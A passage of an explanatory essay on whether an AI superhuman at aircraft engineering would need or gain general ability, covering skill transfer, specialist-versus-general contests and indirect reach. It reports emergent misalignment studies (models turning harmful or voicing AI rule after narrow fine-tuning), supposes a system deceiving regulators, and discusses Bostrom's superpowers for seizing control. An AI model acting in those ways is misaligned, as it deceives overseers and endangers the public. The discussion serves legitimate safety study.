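| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Answering questions in conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

A transfer ratio is therefore specific to a model and training method as well as to a pair of fields. A developer couldn't measure it once for aircraft and contracts and rely on the result for every later system.

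Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works largely by changing which strategies a model prefers. They compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. On one programming question, it used three strategies across 16 answers before training and only one across 16 answers after.

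In their simplified mathematical model, training on one field favours certain strategies, and the preference spreads to similar-looking problems in another field. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy for the new problem is then:

(starting probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable) ÷ (starting probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose that before training, the model uses strategies A, B and C on a problem 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and only B and C are suitable. Its chance of choosing a suitable one is 50%. If training leaves the model using only A and B, in the same proportion as before, that chance falls to 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%. If training leaves it using only B, the chance rises to 100%. The same training can therefore help with one task and hurt another, without adding or removing any knowledge.

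Some apparent transfer may only be more reliable use of an ability the model already had. One way to check is to allow many attempts. On the 2024 mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's first-attempt success rate from about 16% to 33%. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 1,024 attempts was right, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained model 83%, a difference of two problems. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, however, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, which suggests that training sometimes does more than make old solutions more frequent.

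### Which fields help each other

In 2025, Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from each field and tested every copy on all six. This comes close to the procedure above, because each field has a copy with the same amount of direct training.

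The model improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields, but it improved at logic, program prediction and tables mainly after training on those same kinds of problems. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because pretraining had already included a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any practice in reasoning helped the model use that material. They found a similar pattern in a larger model but didn't vary the pretraining to test the explanation.

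*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that skill in one field may not carry over to others. Some of its models learned to write coherent solutions without any pretraining on language. But models trained on mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa.

Training in other fields also improved scores less on harder tests. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model only on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, it scored 21.7 instead of 15.8 on competition mathematics, but 73.1 instead of 82.3 on simple programming tasks. A developer aiming for superhuman engineering would presumably use very difficult problems too, and the model could lose some ordinary skills as a result.

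Skill seems to carry over less readily to fields that depend on knowledge and judgement. Hu and colleagues compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields covered by the training and fell by 3.19 in the others. They then trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each. Training in mathematics improved programming, and the reverse, but neither reliably improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured subjects did improve mathematics and programming.

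*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Performance on open-ended tasks improved less when the rewards came only from a program that checked for correct answers. Training a model for aircraft work using only simulator scores might likewise do little to improve the letters it writes to regulators.

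Social skills can also transfer unevenly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model on six kinds of social task. Training on one kind of price negotiation raised the model's score on another from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised its score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on arranging calendars made it worse at some other tasks. So a system that learns to negotiate with suppliers might be better prepared for talks with investors, but not for every kind of meeting.

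None of these experiments used aircraft design, and most trained small models on a few thousand to tens of thousands of problems. They suggest that engineering training would help most with programming and calculation, and least with legal work and dealing with customers. A superhuman system would need far more training, which could either strengthen these effects or cause more forgetting.

### The common factor in model scores

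Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, much as people do. Researchers have measured this with the same statistical methods that psychologists use for the g factor. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

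Krakauer's own analysis, based partly on scores collected by the research group Epoch AI, gave 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. A simple formula helps with interpreting such figures. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the differences that the first factor explains is:

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, so that is the starting point for comparison, and an average correlation of 0.71 would give about 77%.

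These studies compare different models, so they can't show that a model which becomes superhuman at engineering must become good at everything else. Transfer concerns what happens when one model learns something. Suppose three developers each train a model on separate courses in engineering and law. The developer with the smallest budget gets a model that scores 40 in both subjects, the next gets 60 in both, and the one with the largest budget gets 80 in both. The correlation between the subjects is perfect, even if no engineering lesson has ever improved a model's performance in law.

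Real models' scores rise and fall together for several reasons. Newer models tend to have more training in everything, most models have learned from overlapping internet text, and developers try to improve on the same well-known tests. Krakauer removed the effect of steady improvement over time, and the common factor still explained 77% of the differences. Release date therefore can't be the whole explanation, but size and budget could still contribute, since they can differ even between models released on the same day.

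In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models: Indications of artificial general intelligence or achievement?* (2023), Ilić and Gignac preferred "achievement", since the scores may reflect how much a model has learned. Krakauer also found that the share explained by the common factor fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that models have become more specialised.

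The common factor is still useful for prediction. If a new general model has excellent engineering scores, it is reasonable to expect good law scores too. But this assumes the developer trained the model in the usual way, and someone building a specialist AI for aircraft design might not.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves, even where it adds no skill. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, or wrote that AI should rule over humans, in about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intend or want.

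*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Because the code had the same flaws, the skill of writing insecure code can't explain the change. Instead, a disposition seems to have spread, such as a willingness to deceive the user.

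Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that the network already contained a pattern of activity associated with a harmful persona before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

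A disposition can spread further than a skill, perhaps because pretraining has already exposed the model to many kinds of character. A few thousand examples can then make one of them more likely in every subject, but those examples can't supply knowledge of medicine or contract law that the model never learned.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is more fragile than earlier work implied. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of that recovery depended on differences in the length of the training answers. Some measurements may also count a general loss of ability as misalignment, so the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests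 ability separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

Even harmless training data can affect behaviour in other fields. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on long mathematics solutions made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. While reasoning about a request, the trained models would produce excuses for answering, such as "for educational purposes". Training on solutions without the long reasoning reduced safety much less.

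A developer testing an AI system that designs aircraft would need to measure its behaviour separately from its skill. Training that rewarded the system for hiding a design's weakness from the simulator might make it more willing to mislead a regulator, even if it had learned nothing new about regulation.

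## Judging whether a field can be mastered without general ability

Training a system in engineering may do little to improve its performance in law or medicine. A separate question is whether a system needs abilities outside engineering to become superhuman at engineering. Chess clearly doesn't require broader abilities, since AlphaZero became superhuman at it without being able to do anything else. Nobody has built a comparable system for designing whole aircraft, so the answer there has to come from theory and from contests in other fields.

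When a general system wins such a contest, it shows that breadth is a good way to reach top performance, but not that breadth is necessary, since a specialist might have done as well with more money or better data.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that developers should build specialists. They doubt that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either task.

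Part of the argument is that resources are finite. If a developer divides a training budget *B* equally among *n* unrelated fields, each field gets *B* ÷ *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

But the fields people care about have a lot in common. Suppose that a share *s* of the training teaches things that help in every field, such as reading, arithmetic and checking one's work, and that the rest is divided equally. The useful training for each field is then:

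*B* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

With 100 fields and a shared part of 30%, 30.7% of the general system's budget benefits engineering. A specialist with the same budget would get more than three times as much useful engineering training. But a general system can earn money from customers in all 100 fields. If that gives its developer ten times the budget, the general system gets about three times as much useful engineering training as the specialist. These numbers are invented, but they show that finite resources favour the specialist only when the budgets are similar or the fields share very little.

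Goldfeder and colleagues also point to negative transfer. When a network learns two tasks, examples from one may push a weight up while examples from the other push it down, and the resulting value can suit neither. The tasks may also compete for room in the network. Some developers reduce these conflicts by dividing a model into many sub-networks and sending each piece of input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an acknowledgement that specialisation works better, but to a user such a model is still one system that answers questions in many fields. They accept that a system that specialises internally might match a protein specialist, an exception that covers several leading language models.

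Another argument that a field can be mastered without general ability concerns planning. Finding a sequence of actions to reach a goal can take an infeasible amount of computing in the worst case. A specialist can avoid many of the worst cases because it knows what kind of situation to expect. For example, an aircraft designer can rely on aluminium being as strong tomorrow as it is today.

"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", proposed as an alternative to general intelligence, is still very broad. A system with it could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and would be measured by how fast it learns. The proposal therefore combines narrow competence with wide learning ability. Even if it is right, the best system for designing aircraft might be one that could have learned law just as well.

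### The "no free lunch" theorem

Much of the theoretical case for specialists rests on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for a good candidate by testing one after another, without repeats, and that may use earlier results to choose what to test next. For any two methods *a* and *b*, and any list *y* of *m* test results:

Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

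Each sum runs over every possible problem *f*, meaning every way of assigning scores to the candidates. If all these problems are equally likely, all methods find good candidates equally quickly on average.

For example, suppose an engineer has three heat-resistant panels, each of which will either pass or fail a test. There are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of results. Testing one panel finds a pass in four of them, and testing two finds at least one pass in six. These counts are the same whichever panels the engineer chooses, even if the first result influences the second choice, so across the eight patterns an expert in heat would do no better than someone choosing at random.

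The expert's knowledge is useless here because the eight patterns include every combination, so knowing one panel's result doesn't help predict the others. Results for real panels are related. Suppose ten panels differ only in thickness, and a panel never fails if a thinner one passes. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of results fit this rule, from all ten failing to all ten passing. An engineer who knows the rule can find the thinnest safe panel in at most four tests, by starting near the middle and halving the range each time. The theorem's average also includes the other 1,013 patterns, for which halving the range is not a reliable method.

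In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the theorem applies to a smaller set of problems exactly when every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates gives another problem in the set. Shuffling the panels' results would break the rule about thickness, so the theorem doesn't apply to the panels. Most engineering problems have similar regularities, because strengths and temperatures follow physical laws.

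The theorem therefore shows that a method has to make assumptions that fit its problems, but it doesn't establish how narrow those assumptions have to be. The assumption that similar designs usually perform similarly is useful for wings, engines and bridges. One system could exploit such regularities to beat the best human specialists in every field that people practise. It would still do no better than chance across all conceivable problems, but neither would a specialist aircraft designer.

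### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

LeCun had made a more provocative version of the argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he told a podcast there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember and explore enough lines of play. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people don't notice this because they seem general on all the problems they can imagine, but there are many problems they can't imagine.

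Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he described the brain and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis also thought people's imperfect play at chess mattered less than the fact that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

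Goldfeder and colleagues answered that their argument depends on the limits on time, memory and attention. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, those limits mean it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides agree that finite minds specialise, but they disagree about whether to judge a mind's breadth against all possible problems or against those that matter to people. The second standard is better for assessing an engineering superintelligence, because its customers will not need it to solve problems such as finding patterns in random numbers.

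The 747 is better evidence for Hassabis than the Turing machine because people actually built it. "Given enough time and memory" can mean an impractical amount of either. A person with a pencil could in principle work through an airflow simulation, but it would take millions of years. Evolution never selected people for designing aircraft, so the 747's designers must have relied on a broad ability to learn, although it took thousands of them, with different specialities. Their success shows that broad learning ability can be enough, but not that it is necessary, because evolution never produced a dedicated aircraft designer to compare them with.

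### Yudkowsky and Ngo on difficult engineering

In September 2021, AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo discussed a closely related question, using the example of a system that could design molecular machines far beyond anything people can make. Yudkowsky expected that such a system would, by default, be good at many other things too.

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that difficult engineering is a search for designs that lead to a desired result. The search raises many smaller problems, each with its own goal. He thought training would more easily find a few patterns of reasoning from ends to means that work for all of these problems than a separate trick for each, though separate tricks are possible in principle. The general patterns would also work outside engineering. An aircraft designer trying to save weight might ask what the weight depends on, which of those things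 can be changed, and what each change would make worse. A lawyer could use the same kind of reasoning to try to win a case.

Yudkowsky compared this to teaching a system to drive red cars, which also teaches it to drive blue ones because the skill is almost the same. He also observed that the human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars. In his account, natural selection favoured people who could chip flint tools and outwit one another, and the resulting abilities were later enough to build nuclear power stations.

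Ngo suspected that people group abilities together when they don't understand how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. For example, someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Ngo also thought that the ability to act in the real world comes in degrees. A system trained on experiments lasting a few hours might be brilliant at them but lose track of a month-long project, because nothing in its training had required a long memory.

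He suggested predicting what an engineering system would learn by comparing the extra reward it gets from understanding people with the extra reward it gets from becoming a better engineer. If all its scores come from a heat simulator, the system gets no extra reward for understanding people. Yudkowsky objected that humans developed nuclear power even though natural selection had never rewarded anyone for it.

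*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written version of Ngo's case with Yudkowsky's comments, lists chess, Go, protein folding and two complex video games as challenges that AI systems had met with far less generality than people expected. Ngo predicted that this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky could believe that a system might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, but thought that designing molecular machines was a different kind of problem. He had explained in their conversation that scientists have to invent hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to choose between them, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.

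Yudkowsky thought a system could perhaps design molecular machines without being superhuman at understanding people, so he didn't claim that breadth is strictly necessary. But he said he didn't know how to build such a system and that it wasn't the easiest kind to build. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what training tends to produce, which researchers can study with experiments. The transfer experiments only partly support his view, because training in mathematics helped with programming but not reliably with law or medicine. But they used much easier problems than he had in mind. He also admitted that he had had little success explaining the deeper patterns to other people, which makes it hard to say in advance which engineering tasks would require them.

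### Hanson on the importance of detailed knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson had debated similar questions with Yudkowsky in 2008. Douglas Lenat had concluded from EURISKO, his program for designing war-game fleets, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson was sympathetic to this view. Lenat's next project, Cyc, employed people to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that programs could use. Hanson found it plausible that gathering such knowledge mattered more than finding a better general design.

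In a later post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics. He took a similar view of insects in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, suggesting that their intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If engineering is like this, a superhuman aircraft designer would need to know a huge number of separate things about topics such as metal fatigue, ice, seals and fuel pumps. Few of them would help it do anything else, and it wouldn't need most of what a lawyer knows.

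A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks Hanson's model implied that developers would have to engineer each skill separately, and that deep learning is therefore evidence against it. This is a fair criticism of writing knowledge by hand, since language models learned far more from ordinary text than Cyc's staff ever wrote down. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, generalised even more than he had argued it should. But Hanson's emphasis on content has held up better than Cyc's methods, because language models also need an enormous amount of it. Part of what looks like general ability in a language model may be many pieces of particular knowledge in one network.

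### Programming contests

Competitive programming offers one of the clearest comparisons between a specialist and a general system. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest in which school students write programs to solve six difficult problems. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its general reasoning model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. OpenAI also designed a strategy for choosing answers, in which the system wrote thousands of programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked them to decide which to submit.

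*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a model specialized for competitive programming, with o3, a later general model, on the six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Points |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, in the contest | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, with relaxed limits | 10,000 | 362 |
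| o3, tested afterwards | 50 | 396 |

The general model, o3, won without the hand-made strategy. During training, it had learned to do part of what that strategy did, for example by writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI gave o3 much more reinforcement learning and the version it tested had also seen more recent data. o1-ioi was also a general model with some specialist training added. But the result does show that a specialist's lead can disappear within months if general models are improving quickly. According to OpenAI, the general models it entered in the 2025 contest had no training specific to the IOI, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

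Specialised methods were still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks them, much as OpenAI's hand-made strategy did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the models themselves, training them on selected and artificial programming problems and rewarding programs that run correctly. Specialising may still be the cheapest way for a developer without OpenAI's budget to get a strong result.

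### Mathematical olympiads

Mathematics followed a similar course. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of them and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It had trained by reinforcement learning on millions of formal problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry.

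People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand for these systems, which then spent up to three days on some of them. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six new problems, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. Both were general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. Google had also given its model some special preparation, in the form of a collection of good solutions to learn from and general advice on olympiad problems.

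The general models did better than the specialists of 2024, though the two groups were tested on different problems, but they only matched the best specialist of 2025. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built for mathematics, also solved five of the 2025 problems, and it wrote its proofs in Lean. Formal proofs have a practical advantage, because a program can check them without anyone having to read them. An engineering firm might similarly prefer a specialist whose calculations a program can verify to a general system that is right equally often.

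### Protein structures and medical questions

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. In 2020 its second version entered a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 known structures, using a network with several parts designed for proteins.

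No general language model took part. So AlphaFold is excellent evidence that a specialist can reach the top of a scientific field without general ability, but it provides little evidence about whether a general system with the same data could have done so. Language models had been trained to produce text, while a protein structure consists of thousands of precise coordinates.

Later work suggests that predicting protein structures takes less specialized design than AlphaFold used. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but distinguish building knowledge of proteins into a system from concentrating the system on proteins. SimpleFold, which Apple researchers published in 2025, illustrates this distinction. It uses a standard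 transformer without AlphaFold's protein-specific parts and came close to AlphaFold 2 on common tests, but its developers still trained it on millions of protein structures, most of them predicted by other programs.

*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) tried to turn QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, into a medical specialist. The researchers started with a large database of medical facts, each linking two things. Following several links produces a chain, such as diabetes leading to kidney disease, which causes anaemia. A language model turned each chain into a multiple-choice question about an imaginary patient, so that answering it required every link. A stronger reasoning model wrote out a solution, and two more models checked it. The researchers then fine-tuned QwQ-32B on 24,000 of these questions and solutions.

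Dedhia and colleagues report that the resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, beat leading open and proprietary reasoning models in all 15 categories of a new test, ICD-Bench, and by the most on the hardest questions. But they wrote ICD-Bench from the same medical database as the training questions, using different chains, so their model had been trained on very similar questions and the others had not. On medical tests by other researchers, their headline claim is only that the training improved the base model.

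The title also goes further than the result. A multiple-choice test doesn't compare a system with the best doctors, and the researchers claim only a step towards medical superintelligence. Their model could also already read and reason before they gave it any of their questions. The result is therefore better evidence that a fairly small general model can become a strong specialist than that a specialist can be built without starting from a general model.

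### Engineering design

The closest test to aircraft design is *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), in which Toby Simonds connected language models to a simulator of high-powered rockets and had them design rockets to reach a target altitude or land at a particular spot. After each proposal, a model received the flight results and could revise its design. The general models had extensive knowledge of rocketry, but they made poor use of the results and stopped improving before they reached human level. Simonds then used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a small model with seven billion weights, which beat the larger general models and the human experts.

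This result clearly favors specialist training, but only if engineering is defined narrowly, since nobody built the rockets. The general models were from early 2025 or earlier, and later ones may use simulation results much better.

General models also did poorly on a wider range of tasks. EngDesign, a 2025 benchmark by Xingang Guo and colleagues, contains about a hundred design tasks from nine engineering fields and mostly uses simulation to check whether a design works. The best models tested failed most of the tasks. Many design tasks have several requirements, and a design that misses even one fails.

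Google DeepMind reported a success for general models in the same year. Its AlphaEvolve system asks Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. According to the company, AlphaEvolve improved how Google schedules work in its data centres enough to recover 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that a well-known method from 1969 needs. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system trained specifically to find such methods, had not managed this.

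A specialist won at rocket design and a general model won at multiplication, but both could make a great many attempts and get an automatic score for each one. This may matter more than whether the system is specialized or general.

### Features of a field that favour a specialist

When a system's attempts can be scored quickly, it can learn from practice what it would otherwise have to know already, as AlphaZero did with chess and Simonds's small model did with simulated rockets. A system that had to wait for a wind tunnel test after each attempt would depend far more on existing knowledge, including knowledge from other fields.

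Closed rules help because they protect a specialist from surprises. Nothing outside the rules of Go can affect who wins. But the success of an airliner can depend on fuel taxes or the price of titanium, and a system that has learned only aerodynamics could not anticipate either.

Plentiful data can also replace general knowledge, but generating it may take a lot of computation. For DrivAerNet++, a dataset published in 2024, researchers at MIT simulated the airflow around 8,000 car designs, which took about three million processor-hours, or 375 per car. Even so, the dataset is small compared with the protein structures available to AlphaFold. Hypersonic aircraft also have far less test data than cars to check such simulations against.

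These features make a specialist possible, but they don't ensure that it will be the best system available. Contest programming is easy to score and has fairly closed rules and plenty of data, yet o3, a general model, beat the specialist o1-ioi. One likely reason is that programming uses the same methods as many other tasks, so a general model gets useful practice elsewhere. Another is that developers of general models spend heavily on programming because so many customers want it. A specialist's lead is probably safer in a field like protein structure, which has less in common with ordinary text.

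Most of these conditions vary within a single aircraft project. For the hypersonic airliner, the likely advantages are as follows:

| Task | Scoring | Rules | Data | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling channels behind the nose | Simulator, within hours | Mostly physics | Simulations can supply it | Specialist |
| Flight-control software | Automatic tests and simulated flights | Fairly closed | Plenty of code, little from hypersonic aircraft | General model with extra training |
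| Choosing which test flights to make | Slow and very expensive | Open | Very few flights | General system |
| Safety case for the aviation authority | Months of expert review | Open | Many documents, no close precedent | General system |

A system with no general ability could therefore plausibly become superhuman at designing parts. The evidence doesn't show whether designing the whole aircraft requires general ability, but a developer who wanted results soon would have good reason to start with a general model.

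Several narrow systems together might also be able to do the designer's job. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists where a task needs several, with people engineering the coordination between them, and Dedhia and colleagues imagine general intelligence emerging from interacting specialists. But something would still have to settle the conflicts between an aircraft's parts, and these can involve people as well as physics. For example, a new wing might be louder on take-off when the airline has promised its neighbours a quiet aircraft. A coordinator that could settle these conflicts reliably might need much of the breadth that the specialists didn't need.

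## Working out what the system could reach through what it builds

An AI system that designs aircraft but can't draft a contract might still be able to build a program that can. It could then produce contracts indirectly, so a list of the tasks it can do itself would understate its effects.

Bostrom compared three forms of superintelligence by their direct and indirect reach. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Their direct reaches differ. For example, a fast mind suits a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before, while a collective suits a job that divides into separate parts. But each form could eventually lead to the others, so *Superintelligence 5* describes their indirect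 reach as the same.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to people. If humanity eventually builds a superintelligence, anything that system can do is already within humanity's indirect reach. By this standard, a jet airliner was already within reach of the Wright brothers' generation in 1903. The idea is useful for judging a particular system only if it includes limits on time, money and outside help. A designer that could produce a competent legal program in a week would be general in effect in a way that one needing thirty years would not.

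### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom also listed six abilities that would be especially useful to a system trying to take control of the world, and called them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, another reading-group guide to his book, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a much higher standard than beating the best team in one field.

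| Superpower | What it involves | How much of it an aircraft designer might have |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | A lot, if its field includes chips and AI software |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents | Long project plans, but little practice against opponents |
| Social manipulation | Persuading people and organisations | Little, unless its field includes investors and regulators |
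| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Some, from checking flight software for faults |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | The most, at least in aviation |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that makes money | One kind of work, though a valuable one |

Some of these abilities could produce the rest. A system good enough at improving AI could give itself social skills, and a system good at strategy might arrange for human programmers to improve it.

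Bostrom was undecided about engineering. He thought a specialised system might have the technology research superpower and no other skills, especially if mastering one technology were enough to produce many powerful inventions. But he also thought it might need broad abilities to interpret what users want, predict how a design will behave in use, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. Most of these needs arise once the field includes the whole aircraft.

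In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people enormous power over other animals. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a person is to a mouse.

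Other people's reactions also limit what a system can do with a superpower. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worries about a trading program that gathers trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on developing more general AI. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. Competition authorities would probably intervene in a similar way if one aircraft company took every order in the world.

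### Building what the system lacks

An engineering superintelligence would arguably be general in effect. Building AI systems is a kind of engineering, so it would be better at this than any human developer. Human developers have already built AI systems that are useful in law, medicine and finance, so it could build better ones in those fields and any other.

This fails on the narrow reading of engineering, because sizing a wing rib doesn't involve building AI. It is plausible on the middle reading, but several other things also have to be true.

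The system will build a legal program only if something prompts it to. A system that is asked only for wings and rewarded only by a simulator may never have a reason to build one. But a request can supply that reason without mentioning law. If a customer asks for an airliner that the authorities will certify, a good planner would notice that a program that can write safety cases would help. A customer could also ask for a legal program directly. So this obstacle lasts only as long as somebody controls what people can ask for and what the system may do to fulfill their requests.

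The system must also identify what it lacks. An AI designer with no legal training could write a bad contract without realising it, since AI systems tend to judge their own reliability less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. Instead of relying on introspection, it could take professional examinations or compare its contracts with ones that lawyers wrote. This works for gaps that somebody has thought to test, but others might come to light only when, for example, the aviation authority rejects an application after two years of review.

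Data, computing power and time are more practical obstacles. Training a leading general model from scratch takes months and a lot of money. But the system could start with a model whose weights are public, such as gpt-oss-120b, and train it further on published court judgments. It could also earn money to buy more data and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback loop in its model of AI progress, where better AI brings in more revenue to spend on the chips and data that improve it further.

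Money can't remove every shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some data doesn't exist in a form a developer could buy, such as what officials say to each other before they reject a design. In fields where experiments are slow, a new specialist would still have to wait for results.

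Starting from a public model also weakens the argument because any competent programmer can download the same model and train it on the same judgments. A legal program of that quality is therefore already within many people's indirect reach. The engineering superintelligence makes a difference only if it can build something much better than other developers can.

### Judging a product in an unfamiliar field

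The hardest obstacle is checking whether the product works. A system that is superhuman at engineering can test a wing, but it may be unable to tell a brilliant legal argument from one that only sounds brilliant.

Suppose that it builds 100 negotiating programs, and five of them are better than the best human negotiators. Its test accepts 90% of these five but also wrongly accepts 20% of the other 95. On average, the share of accepted programs that are really superhuman is:

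4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 19) ≈ 19%

If the test wrongly accepted only 2% of the weaker programs, the share would be 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1.9) ≈ 70%. So the quality of the test matters as much as skill at building, and designing a good test of negotiation takes some knowledge of negotiation.

The system doesn't have to be an expert in a field to build a program for it, but it does need a reliable way to test the program. AlphaGo's developers could not have found its best moves themselves, but they could tell from the rules of Go whether it had won. Programmers who didn't speak Hungarian could check a translation program against existing human translations. To test a legal program, the system could use old cases with known outcomes or pay lawyers to compare drafts.

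These substitutes work well up to the level of the people who provide them. Lawyers can choose the better of two contracts if they can understand what makes it better, but they might reject a contract whose advantages nobody has thought of. Real-world results would show which contract is better, but a badly written clause may cause no trouble for ten years.

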